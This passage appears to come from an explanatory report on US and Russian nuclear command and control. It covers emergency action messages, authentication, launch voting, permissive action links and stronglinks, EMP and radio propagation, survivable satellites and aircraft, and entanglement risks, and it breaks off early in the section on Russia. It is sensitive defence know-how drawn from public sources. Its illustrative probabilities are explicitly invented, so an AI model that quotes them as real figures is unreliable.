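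The surviving forces also need someone to command them. By Blair's count, the two American submarines typically on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads, and submarines could wait months for an order. But Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who expected to die, or who thought the command system was fragile, might feel pressure to act while the system still worked. Both they and Blair therefore want command links that would survive an attack.

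Blair would eliminate the silo-based missiles, along with the option to launch on warning. But Chambers and colleagues would keep prompt launch because an enemy that could not count on destroying the ICBMs in their silos would be less likely to attack. They also count failure to act in time as a possible error, since a president who distrusted the available information might decline to strike missiles that the enemy was about to fire.

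Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack." While the enemy's missiles were in flight, the president would decide to retaliate but order the forces to wait until a set time. That would presumably leave time to cancel the order if no warheads landed, though a real attack could destroy many of the waiting ICBMs. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it could weaken deterrence and worry American allies.

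## How an order becomes a launch

Once officers in the Pentagon's war room have confirmed the president's identity, they turn the president's choice into an emergency action message, the short coded order that American nuclear forces act on. Crews in missile launch centers, submarines and bombers check the message against codes they already hold. They then unlock and launch their weapons, using steps that differ for each force.

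### Writing and sending the message

The Federation of American Scientists reports that an emergency action message is only about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The Federation's account, in which missile crews enter the number of a prepared plan, is more plausible than the one in War on the Rocks, in which they type target coordinates into their computers. If each set of coordinates took 15 characters, ten targets would fill the whole message.

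The war room sends the message over several links at once, including satellites and radio broadcasts from aircraft. A crew needs only one readable copy. If three links each had a 70 percent chance of working and failed independently, at least one copy would arrive about 97 percent of the time. The extra copies strengthen positive control without weakening negative control, because a crew must authenticate whichever copy it receives.

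The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72, Nuclear Operations* (2020) describes the order passing from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders and then to the crews. None of these officers has to approve the order, so the sequence is best read as the message's route. The Federation describes the war room broadcasting the order to the launch crews, which would save time.

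### Authenticating the president and the message

The war room uses the code on the president's card only to identify who is giving the order, and launch crews do not use it. To check that the message came from a command post entitled to send it, crews compare codes in the message with codes on a sealed card in their own safe. Hays writes that the military distributes these sealed authenticators in advance and that their codes are valid only for a limited time. A broken seal would warn the crew that somebody might have copied the code.

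A forger would have little chance of guessing the code. Its real length is secret, but a code of six characters, each a letter or a digit, would have 36⁶ possibilities, or about 2.2 billion.

The Air Force's procedures require crews to confirm that an order is "valid and authentic." The doctrine does not define the two words, but a genuine message could fail the check by arriving too garbled to use, and a forgery could fail it even if it were perfectly formed.

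A match shows only that the sender had the right codes. If staff in the war room encoded the wrong plan by mistake, every crew would receive and authenticate the same wrong order. A group of insiders with access to the message codes might also send an order that no president had given. The Air Force therefore restricts access to the codes and the equipment. Hays adds that the system splits critical information so that no single person has enough to complete the procedure.

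### Missile crews

An ICBM squadron has up to 50 missiles and five underground launch centers, each with a crew of two officers. According to the Federation, every crew authenticates the order, enters the plan number and uses the codes in the message to unlock the missiles. At the set time the two officers turn their keys together. This counts as one vote, and the missiles launch when two of the five centers have voted.

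A simple calculation shows why a designer might choose two. Suppose an attack leaves each center with a 50 percent chance of being able to carry out a real order, and each crew has a one in a thousand chance of trying to launch without an order at some point. Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the crews act independently.

| Votes required | Chance that a real order succeeds | Chance of an unauthorized launch |
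|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 81% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two votes instead of one lowers reliability by 16 percentage points but makes an unauthorized launch 500 times less likely. Requiring a third would make an unauthorized launch rarer still, but a real order would then fail half the time. In practice, a rogue crew would also need the unlock codes. Voting does not protect against a false order that passes authentication, because all five crews would believe it.

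The low threshold also limits what a refusal can achieve. The Federation points out that the missiles would still launch if six of the squadron's ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers could block the launch if each belonged to a different crew, because only one center would still have two officers willing to turn their keys.

If an attack destroyed the launch centers, officers aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. The U.S. Department of Defense describes this airborne launch control system as a backup to the centers on the ground. The aircraft can also relay the president's order to submarines, bombers and any centers that survive. Hayes finds public evidence of twice-yearly tests that simulate a launch electronically, in addition to the yearly test launch from the air.

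### Submarine crews

Everyone who must agree to a submarine launch is on board, because crews on other vessels cannot vote on it. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, open a safe to get the key that the fire-control system requires. The Federation reports that a launch requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Any one of them could delay the launch by refusing, at least until the captain found a replacement. A single missile officer on land has much less power to stop a launch.

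For most of the Cold War, American submarine crews had everything they needed to launch, because the Navy worried that a submarine might lose contact when an order mattered most. To prevent an unauthorized launch, the Navy relied on the number of people who would have to cooperate in one. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, states that crews now need an authorization code from outside the submarine.

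The outside code strengthens negative control because the crew cannot launch without it, even if they all agree to. It also makes retaliation depend on communications, since a submarine could survive an attack undamaged and still be unable to fire if no message carrying the code reached it.

### Bomber crews

Commanders can order bombers into the air without ordering an attack, which protects the aircraft from incoming missiles and leaves the president's decision open. To use their weapons, the crews need a separate authorization code, which goes into a circuit that prepares the bombs or cruise missiles for arming. A bomber that takes off without the code is therefore still under negative control.

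A bomber's long flight gives the president time to reconsider an attack. A bomber flying 8,000 km at 800 km per hour would take ten hours to reach its target. If it carried cruise missiles with a range of 2,400 km, it could release them after seven hours, and they would fly for another three. The president could recall the bomber during those seven hours but could not recall the missiles after their release. A crew carrying bombs could turn back until shortly before reaching the target.

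### Locks, pairs and screening

The safeguards around a launch protect against different failures, and some matter more for one kind of control than the other.

| Safeguard | Control it mainly serves | Failure it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Several links for one message | Positive | Loss of a link |
| Airborne launch control | Positive | Loss of the underground launch centers |
| Message authentication | Negative | A forged order to launch |
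| Two-person rule | Negative | One person acting alone |
| Votes from two launch centers | Negative | One crew acting alone |
| Coded locks | Negative | Use of a weapon by people who have it but have no order |
| Personnel screening | Both | An unreliable or incompetent person in a nuclear job |

The Department of Defense says that under the two-person rule, each person must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task at hand, so a guard who did not understand the equipment would not count as one of the two. The rule cannot stop two people who have agreed to break it. It also weakens positive control, since an injury to one person could prevent the other from carrying out a genuine order.

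Some coded locks control the delivery system, using launch codes for missiles and submarines and authorization codes for bombers. Others, called permissive action links, are in the weapon or attached to it, so they would also hinder a thief who had removed a bomb from its aircraft. Hays writes that designers meant these links to slow the process and allow a last human check, though the Department of Defense's description does not mention that purpose. Not every weapon has every type of lock.

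Another device, the stronglink, protects against accidents. This switch keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. It lets energy through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a damaged wire is extremely unlikely to produce, and a wrong pattern makes it lock. Each modern firing system has two independent stronglinks. A person must enter the pattern for one of them, because engineers do not allow the weapon to store it. The pattern for the other usually comes from sensors that detect the motion of a real flight. A weapon in a burning storage building should therefore receive neither pattern.

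Before anyone starts a nuclear job, officials carry out a security investigation and a medical evaluation, review the person's record, check professional qualifications and hold an interview. Later evaluations can lead to removal. Screening supports negative control by keeping out people who might misuse a weapon, and positive control by keeping out people who might fail under pressure. But it is imperfect. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers in Montana who had passed the screening had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating.

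### What a president can take back

An operational ballistic missile cannot be recalled or ordered to destroy itself in flight (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2020). Test missiles carry a destruct system, which safety officers use if a flight goes wrong. Fitting one to operational missiles would give a president a last chance to correct a mistake, but an enemy who learned the code could destroy the American force in flight.

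The time available to cancel a launch order depends on the type of force. ICBMs can launch so soon after the order arrives that a cancellation would probably come too late, unless the order had set a later launch time. Submarines take longer to fire, but they may be hard to reach with a cancellation. If one arrived after a submarine had started firing, it could still stop the launch of the remaining missiles.

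The military calls an order to stop nuclear operations "termination." Larsen notes that this includes stopping them at the end of a war. Crews have to authenticate termination orders too, because an enemy could otherwise stop a retaliation by broadcasting a false ceasefire order, which would be a failure of positive control. The Air Force therefore guards the means of ordering termination as closely as the means of ordering a strike.

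Some weapons have a command disablement system, which lets a person ruin essential parts without causing an explosion, for instance if a base is about to be overrun. Others have an active protection system that detects tampering and automatically damages the parts. Both systems prevent the use of a captured weapon, but they also make it useless to its owner.

### How commanders learn what happened

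To end a war or order another strike, a president would need to know which orders the forces had carried out. Harvey, a former Pentagon official, lists lasting control of the surviving forces among the command system's basic functions. That control would depend on several incomplete sources of information.

Crews report back on what they have done. Reporting is hardest for submarines, because a radio transmission could reveal their position. American warning satellites would also detect the launch of American missiles, and detonation sensors on GPS satellites would record the explosions. But if an expected explosion did not occur, the sensors could not show whether the missile had failed, the enemy had shot it down or the crew had never launched it.

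Analysts then carry out a battle damage assessment, which covers physical destruction, harm to civilians and the effect on the enemy's military operations. A crater beside a command bunker does not prove that the bunker has stopped working. Confirming whether it has could take much longer than counting explosions, and a president might have to decide on a second strike before analysts know.

### A valid order and no one to ask

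Suppose a crew receives a message, the codes match, and every other communication link has failed. The crew cannot ask whether the president is still alive or whether anyone has canceled the order.

Once the proper orders have gone out, U.S. Air Force doctrine requires weapon crews to respond promptly using standard procedures, and the published text includes no requirement to call back for confirmation. The LeMay Center, the Air Force's doctrine office, released an update in August 2025, so the current wording may differ. The approach has probably not changed, because if crews had to confirm each order, an enemy could prevent retaliation by cutting the link they use to call back.

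A crew that loses contact without receiving a message has no order and no codes, so it should not be able to launch, even if it has good reason to think that Washington has been destroyed.

The isolated crew's options after receiving a valid message depend on where it is. A submarine crew could complete the launch, since everyone it needs is on board and isolation is a normal part of a patrol. A bomber crew could continue to its target. A missile crew would have only one of the two votes, so another center or an aircraft would also have to act. Official documents do not show whether a lone surviving center can still launch after a delay, as it reportedly could during the Cold War.

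This case is most dangerous when the order has been canceled. If the termination message went out after the crew's last link failed, the crew would act on the original order, believing it still stood. The time limit on the codes would eventually make an old message useless, but not soon enough to help if the cancellation came a few minutes after the order.

The crew would also have little basis for judging whether the order was lawful. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but a plan number and a set of codes would not show why the president had chosen the strike or what was happening at the target. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

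## Communications and command posts built to survive attack

Because crews cannot launch without a valid order, an enemy could weaken American retaliation by delaying or blocking orders, without destroying any weapons. American planners expected the Soviet Union to try this, according to Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*. Many war games and Strategic Air Command studies began with a nuclear salvo against Washington and explosions high above Nebraska, meant to knock out power and telephones. Such an attack could work without silencing every command post, because retaliation would be "ragged" and do less damage if some crews received the order late and others never received it.

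To help its command system survive an attack, the United States uses several kinds of communication link that fail for different reasons and puts some command posts in aircraft. Carter (1985) argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that these systems might matter as much as the weapons in deterring an attack.

### How an attack breaks a link

Blast destroys fixed facilities near the explosion, such as antennas, telephone exchanges and command posts. Burying a cable protects it unless the explosion is nearby, but the exchange at its end may be in an ordinary building.

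An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) reaches much farther. When a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons loose from air molecules about 20 to 40 km up. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a burst of radio energy that peaks within a few billionths of a second. Cables and antennas pick up the burst, and the surge can burn out connected electronics. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines.

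The pulse affects everything in the explosion's line of sight, so the horizon formula for radars also gives the radius of the affected area. For an explosion 400 km up, the radius is 6,371 × arccos(6,371/6,771), or about 2,200 km. One explosion above Nebraska could affect most of the contiguous United States. Engineers protect equipment by enclosing it in metal and fitting filters to every wire that enters. Optical fiber does not pick up the pulse, but the amplifiers along it can fail.

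Nuclear explosions also disturb the ionosphere, the layer of electrically charged air that begins about 60 km up. High-frequency (HF) radio reaches distant receivers by reflecting off the upper part of the ionosphere. Radioactive debris from an explosion frees many more electrons in the lower part, where they collide with air molecules and turn the signal's energy into heat, which can block an HF link for hours.

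Higher frequencies are absorbed much less, because the absorption exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. If a disturbed layer lets through only one ten-billionth (10⁻¹⁰) of a signal at 10 megahertz (MHz), the exponent at 300 MHz is 900 times smaller, and about 97 percent of the signal gets through. Patches of uneven ionization can still scatter the signal and make it flicker, so satellite links need error-correcting codes that spread each piece of a message over time.

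A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. The usual defense is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver jump together among many frequencies in a secret order. A jammer that cannot predict the next jump has to spread its power across the whole band. This multiplies the power it needs by roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate, so short messages sent slowly are the hardest to jam. Against a link that carries 2,400 bits per second over a band 2 gigahertz (GHz) wide, the jammer needs about 800,000 times as much power as it would against a fixed channel. At 8 million bits per second, it needs only 250 times as much.

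Cyberattacks affect the computers that handle a radio signal, not the signal itself. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* distinguishes integrity, meaning that a message arrives accurate and complete, from confidentiality, meaning that only the intended recipients can read it. Good cryptography protects both, but it cannot deliver a message through a switch that an intruder has shut down. An intrusion is more likely to cause delay or loss than a forged message, because a forger would also need the authentication codes. Commanders may not know who was responsible, and IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, recommends planning as though nobody could immediately tell.

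An enemy could also attack communications satellites with missiles, lasers or other satellites. A rocket would take hours to climb to geosynchronous orbit, which would give some warning. Jamming a satellite or attacking its ground stations would be quicker.

### What each link can carry

The table gives approximate figures from general radio engineering. The exact performance of the military equipment is secret.

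| Link | Frequency | Data rate (bits per second) | Reach | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlines | Not radio | Thousands to billions | Fixed sites | Cut cables, destroyed exchanges, cyberattack |
| Very low frequency (VLF) | 3–30 kHz | 50 to a few hundred | Thousands of km, and 10 to 20 m into the sea | Huge transmitters, low data rate |
| High frequency (HF) | 3–30 MHz | Up to about 10,000 | Thousands of km | Disturbed ionosphere, jamming |
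| Ultra high frequency (UHF), direct | 225–400 MHz | Thousands or more | To the horizon | Short reach |
| Extremely high frequency (EHF) satellites | 44 GHz up, 20 GHz down | 75 to 8 million | Most of the world except the polar regions | Few satellites, heavy rain |

In peacetime, landlines are the best links between command centers, radar sites and missile bases, but they cannot reach a submarine or a bomber in flight. Direct UHF radio connects aircraft with one another and with missile silos. It reaches only as far as the horizon, which is about 340 km away for an aircraft 9 km up, so the crew has to fly fairly near a missile field to launch the missiles there. Two aircraft at that height can talk across 680 km, and during the Cold War the Air Force planned to pass orders across the country through a chain of them.

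VLF is slow but hard to black out. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse Survivable Low Frequency Communication System* (2025) explains that a VLF wave is about as long as the gap between the ground and the bottom of the ionosphere. The gap acts as a waveguide, carrying the signal around the globe with little loss. Nuclear explosions lower the bottom of the ionosphere and can weaken the signal on some paths, but they do not usually block it. Low-frequency waves, from 30 to 300 kHz, follow the Earth's surface and depend even less on the ionosphere.

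### Why messages to submarines are short

Seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave entering it drives currents in the water, and those currents drain the wave's energy. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its starting value:

δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ),

where f is the frequency in hertz, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per meter, almost the same as in a vacuum) and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per meter for seawater. With these values put in, the formula becomes roughly 250/√f meters.

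At 20 kHz, √f is about 141, so the skin depth is 1.8 m. Power falls with the square of amplitude, so each 2 m of water cuts the signal's power to about a tenth. A receiver 10 m down gets about 1/76,000 of the power just below the surface, and one 20 m down gets about one part in 6 billion. HF radio is useless under water, with a skin depth of 8 cm at 10 MHz, and satellite signals are absorbed within millimeters.

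At 76 hertz the skin depth is 29 m, so a submarine 100 m down would still receive about a thousandth of the power. The U.S. Navy used this frequency, in the extremely low frequency (ELF) band, at transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan until they shut down in 2004, according to CSIS. Because a 76-hertz wave is almost 4,000 km long, the Navy used the ground as part of the antenna. It strung about 135 km of cable over poorly conducting rock, which forced the return current deep underground. The system reportedly needed about 15 minutes to send three letters. At that rate, a 150-character order would have taken more than 12 hours, so the Navy used ELF mainly to tell a submarine to come up and receive messages over a faster channel.

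Low frequencies are slow because they leave little room for a wide channel. Claude Shannon's formula gives the highest error-free data rate of a noisy channel as

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the channel's width in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A VLF channel might be 100 hertz wide, because an antenna much shorter than the wave works well only near one frequency. If signal and noise are equally strong, the limit is 100 bits per second. At depths where the receiver's own noise is the main problem, going 2 m deeper would cut the limit to about 14.

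An order of 150 characters, at 8 bits each, is 1,200 bits long and takes 24 seconds to send at 50 bits per second, not counting repeats or error correction. A one-megabyte photograph would take about 44 hours. A submarine can therefore receive an order to carry out a prepared plan, but not a briefing on why the president chose it.

VLF links require long antennas at both ends. A 20 kHz wave is 15 km long, and an antenna radiates efficiently only if its length is a sizable fraction of the wavelength. Fixed VLF stations use fields of wires hung from towers hundreds of meters high, which makes the stations easy targets. An aircraft can trail a wire instead. The E-6B, the Navy's relay aircraft, has one about 8 km long, half a wavelength at 19 kHz. It flies in tight circles so that most of the wire hangs down, because a horizontal wire radiates VLF waves poorly. The E-4B, a larger flying command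 post, stores a 15,000-foot (4.6 km) wire in its tail, according to *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* (Cenciotti, 2026).

The submarine tows its receiving antenna closer to the surface than its hull. The antenna is either a buoyant wire hundreds of meters long or a buoy. The submarine cannot reply by VLF because it has no room for the transmitter. To use a satellite, it must raise an antenna above the water, which could reveal its position.

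### The satellites that carry orders

The main satellite link for nuclear orders is Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF), a group of six satellites in geosynchronous orbit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first was launched in August 2010, and AEHF is the replacement for Milstar, a Cold War design. Both systems use frequencies high enough for signals to pass through a disturbed ionosphere and to hop between frequencies across a very wide band.

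Short waves also allow narrow beams. A dish's beam width in degrees is about 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At 44 GHz the wavelength is 6.8 mm, so a dish one meter across forms a beam about half a degree wide. At 300 MHz the same dish would be almost nondirectional. Narrow beams make a terminal's transmission hard for an enemy on the ground to detect, and a jammer outside the satellite's receiving beam has little effect. The satellites also pass messages directly to one another, so an order can cross the world without passing through a ground station that an enemy might have destroyed.

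The slow fielding of terminals has limited the system. The Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T) connects fixed and airborne command posts to AEHF satellites. Each terminal must change frequencies in sync with the satellite, which requires a secret key and a precise clock, and must keep working after an electromagnetic pulse. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in February 2024 that the constellation was fully deployed but that the command post terminals were only "nearing fully-fielded status."

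Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS) is due to replace the AEHF satellites for nuclear messages. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites, awarded Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for the first two ESS satellites, with options for two more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* (the article's text gives $2.8 billion) reports that Boeing expects to deliver both by 2031 and that the Space Force wants a first usable capability by 2032. The oldest AEHF satellite, designed for 14 years in orbit, would then be almost 22 years old.

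The Space Force describes the first ESS satellites as a step toward a larger and more varied constellation. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the service's chief, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command ran through 400 of them. As with the warning satellites, larger numbers would protect against missiles but not against a fault in shared software. It would also be difficult to harden hundreds of small satellites as thoroughly as a few large ones.

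### Command centers on the ground

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Command and Control*, an older survey, lists three fixed command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, Strategic Command's Global Operations Center near Omaha, and Site R. The Omaha center can take over if the Pentagon is lost. Site R is inside a mountain in southern Pennsylvania, about 100 km from Washington, far enough that an attack on the capital would not also destroy it. The survey also lists a mobile command center that travels by road.

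Hardening protects a command center from a near miss but not from repeated accurate strikes. If a warhead must land within 200 m to destroy a bunker, and half of the attacker's warheads land that close, one warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying it. Four have a 94 percent chance if they work independently. Russia has more than enough warheads to aim several at each of a few known locations. The fixed centers are therefore most useful before an attack lands, in a limited war that spares them, or as targets that draw warheads away from something else.

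### Command posts in the air

The four E-4Bs are converted Boeing 747s that serve as the National Airborne Operations Center, which can replace the Pentagon's war room. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *E-4B* lists a capacity of up to 111 people, protection against electromagnetic pulse, and an endurance of 12 hours without refueling. From the aircraft, a president or defense secretary could confer with commanders and send orders to conventional and nuclear forces.

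The Air Force says at least one E-4B is always "on alert 24 hours a day, 7 days a week," with a watch team "at one of many bases." This means the aircraft waits on the ground, although popular accounts sometimes describe one as always in the air. Roughton (2014), in *Airborne Pentagon E-4B Alert Crews Ready to Jump into Action*, interviewed crews who stayed within earshot of a horn while the aircraft stood connected to power, with three maintainers on board who could start the engines. Continuous flight would also strain a fleet of four. Keeping one aircraft up all year takes 8,760 flying hours, or an average of six hours a day from each aircraft, including any in maintenance.

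The confusion probably comes from another aircraft, the EC-135. From 1961 the Air Force kept at least one of these modified tankers in the air at all times, with a general and staff on board, as a backup for Strategic Air Command's headquarters. The mission was nicknamed Looking Glass because it mirrored the command post on the ground. The continuous flights ended on July 24, 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

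Ground alert saves money and wear, but the aircraft needs enough warning to escape. Officials do not disclose how fast an E-4B can take off. Suppose the alarm sounds three minutes after a submarine fires a missile with a 15-minute flight, and the aircraft takes off six minutes after the alarm. At an average of 200 m per second, it would be 72 km from the base when the warhead arrived. With a 10-minute missile flight, it would be only 12 km away, where a large explosion could still damage it. Moving the aircraft among many bases helps because an attacker must first know which base to target.

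The Navy's E-6B, based on the Boeing 707, has two roles. In the Take Charge and Move Out (TACAMO) role, it receives an emergency action message and relays it to submarines on VLF through its trailing wire. In the Airborne Command Post role, which kept the name Looking Glass, it carries a Strategic Command battle staff and the airborne launch control system for ICBMs. The aircraft can cover an ocean with VLF from almost anywhere, but it must be within the radio horizon of the silos to use the launch control system.

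The E-4B cannot send launch commands to ICBMs, but it can send a launch order for someone else to carry out. TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role* reports that the Air Force once fitted one with the launch system for a test but decided that using the planes for this mission would cost too much.

### Replacing the aircraft

Both types are old, and the United States is replacing them through three programs. The Navy wants its next aircraft to serve only submarines, so the Air Force has to find a different aircraft for Looking Glass.

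| Present aircraft | Job | Successor | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B (4) | Command center for national leaders | E-4C (6 to 8 planned) | Early flight tests |
| E-6B (16) | Relay to submarines | E-130J (31 planned) | First airframe delivered, not yet converted |
| The same E-6Bs | Airborne command post and ICBM launch | Looking Glass-Next | No aircraft chosen |

Sierra Nevada Corporation won the E-4C contract in 2024 and is converting secondhand 747s from Korean Air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center* reports that the first test flight took place on August 7, 2025, and that deliveries are due to run through 2036. The company has bought five aircraft, one fewer than the Air Force's minimum. The magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports that the Air Force asked for $2.2 billion for fiscal 2027 and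 that the critical design review, the check before a design becomes final, will last through fiscal 2029.

Until then, the four E-4Bs have to stay in service. Leaumont and Cardoza, leaders of the unit that flies them, wrote in *An overview of the NAOC and E-4B Nightwatch* that maintenance was about 35 percent understaffed and that the unit had acquired thousands of spare parts from a retired NASA 747.

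The E-130J is a converted C-130J-30, a four-engine turboprop transport. *U.S. Navy Receives First C-130J-30 for TACAMO Program* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Navy accepted the first airframe on October 15. Northrop Grumman will now install the communications equipment. TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* gives the planned total as 31, including six for development. At an average of $733 million each, including research, they would cost almost $23 billion. A C-130 flies lower and more slowly than a 707, so it takes longer to reach its station. But it can use many more airfields, including rough ones, which would make the fleet harder to destroy on the ground.

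GAO found in July that contractors were having to make existing equipment lighter to fit the smaller aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*). The decision to begin production has slipped by about a year, to April 2029. The program office told GAO that it was on track but supplied no supporting documents. Operational testing will start in June 2033 at the earliest, and the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to fiscal 2038.

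For Looking Glass-Next, the Air Force could add the launch equipment to the E-4C, convert a C-130 as Congress has suggested, or adapt a business jet. It expected to settle its acquisition strategy by September 2026, but in August TWZ still described the effort as in its very early stages. Using the E-4C would avoid developing another aircraft. But the fleet of six to eight aircraft would then have two jobs, one near the president and the other near the missile fields, and losing one aircraft would weaken both.

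### How much of the system would survive

Harvey (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, judged that the system was basically the one in place since the 1970s, with some upgrades. Its age alone does not show that it would fail. Survivability depends on the task, because getting one short order to the submarines is much easier than directing a war for weeks. Aircraft can stay in the air for a time by refueling from tankers, but they eventually need a runway, spare parts and a rested crew.

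Even the short order depends on several things in a row. A lawful leader must be alive and in contact, at least one command post must be working, and at least one relay must reach the submarines. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of surviving in contact, each of three command posts has a 50 percent chance, and each of three relays has a 60 percent chance. If all of these are independent, the chance that the order gets through is

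0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.66.

Doubling the number of relays raises this only to 0.70, whereas improving the leader's chance to 90 percent raises it to 0.74. These invented figures illustrate why buying more radio links may not fix the weakest part. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American research group, warns in *Report Release Webinar* (Mahnken, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) of a "growing threat of nuclear decapitation," meaning an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces.

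The same system looks stronger to an attacker, who must stop every copy of the order to escape retaliation. If ten separate routes remained and each had a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be only 35 percent. An American planner would call a 10 percent survival rate for each route a disaster, but an enemy leader would be foolish to risk a country on a 35 percent chance of success. So a command system can be too fragile for a carefully controlled war and still deter a surprise attack.

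That argument is weaker if the routes can fail together. A cyberattack on common equipment might disable several at once, and if the leader is killed, the number of routes doesn't matter until officers find a successor. The argument also assumes a calm attacker. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, connects growing threats to command systems with strategic instability. A government that expects to lose its links might act early, and its enemy might also act early because it fears this.

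### Sharing links with conventional forces

AEHF and many other parts of the system carry messages for both conventional and nuclear forces. Sharing saves money, since a second set of four satellites would add $5.6 billion at the ESS contract price of $1.4 billion each, before launch costs. It also keeps crews in practice and gives an order more possible paths. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems too.

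An enemy might attack a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces to win a conventional battle, but appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Acton (2018), a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this overlap "entanglement" and describes three ways it could cause escalation. The country attacked might misread the attack as the start of a nuclear war. It might fear losing its ability to retaliate and strike while it still could. Or it might try to limit the damage from a possible nuclear war, for instance by destroying enemy missiles, before it lost the sensors and links needed to do so.

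Acton's main example is the American warning network. China or Russia would have a strong military reason to attack it in a conventional war because its sensors also help American defenses shoot down conventional missiles. Even a few successful attacks could leave the United States much less able to detect a nuclear launch. Cyber operations add another problem because a defender who finds an intruder in a warning computer cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable it.

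Some evidence suggests that such attacks need not escalate. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow than if the United States had attacked the radar.

Some strategists see an advantage in entanglement, because an enemy might leave a shared satellite alone for fear of a nuclear response. The Trump administration's 2018 posture review openly made that threat, saying the United States might consider nuclear use after an attack on its command and control. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, called the threat the wrong solution to the right problem. It would be hard to carry out against an attacker nobody could identify, and hard to believe if the attack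 caused only a few hours of jamming.

Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces would make an attacker's intentions clearer, and the Space Force is moving partly in that direction. ESS will take over AEHF's nuclear role, while other satellites are to provide jam-resistant links for conventional forces. But separation also shows an enemy exactly which satellites to destroy to block a nuclear order, and both kinds of force will still share the warning sensors. As a more immediate step, Acton proposes requiring officials who plan conventional attacks or buy shared equipment to consider how an enemy might misread the loss of a dual-use system.

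## How Russia's system is organized

Russia's leaders and command links are as exposed to a first strike as America's, and Russia would probably have less warning of one. Soviet designers responded by splitting the order to retaliate into two steps. Political leaders give permission when they only suspect an attack, and the launch order normally follows once nuclear explosions have confirmed the attack. An American president who wants to launch before warheads land has to make the whole decision at once.

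Little is public about this system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig, says there is almost no information about Russian command and control. It draws heavily on Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the Soviet system. Most accounts of the present arrangement therefore describe Soviet procedures that outside experts believe Russia has kept.

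### Who can order nuclear use

Under Russian doctrine, the president, who is also supreme commander of the armed forces, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, the body that plans and directs military operations, would advise the president and help transmit the order. Each of the three has a Cheget, a portable terminal that journalists call the nuclear briefcase. The Chegets connect to Kavkaz, a secure network for the leaders' conference calls, and Kavkaz connects to a wider command network called Kazbek. A separate terminal, Krokus, shows senior officers how large a reported attack is and where the warheads seem likely to land.

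Accounts differ on whether the president can act alone. The magazine Russian Life (2025) reports that the other two terminals must confirm the president's authorization. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) finds no reliable information about who has to be on the call, but thinks the Soviet general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The fact that the minister and the chief have terminals doesn't show that the president needs their approval, because they would need the terminals just to join the call.

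The 2001 chapter describes a safeguard against a president who wanted to strike first. The system will not pass a launch order until the early-warning network has produced a "missile attack" signal. If nobody had attacked Russia, officers at the General Staff's central command post would have to create that signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defense minister. An American defense secretary cannot hold up an order this way. A Russian president could presumably dismiss a minister who refused, but that would take time and alert other people.

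According to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Russia's new National Defense Command and Control Center began work on December 1, 2014, taking over from the General Staff headquarters that had commanded the armed forces for fifty years. One of its three main control centers is for the strategic nuclear forces.

### From the first alarm to the launch order

In Podvig's reconstruction, an order to retaliate would go through six steps:

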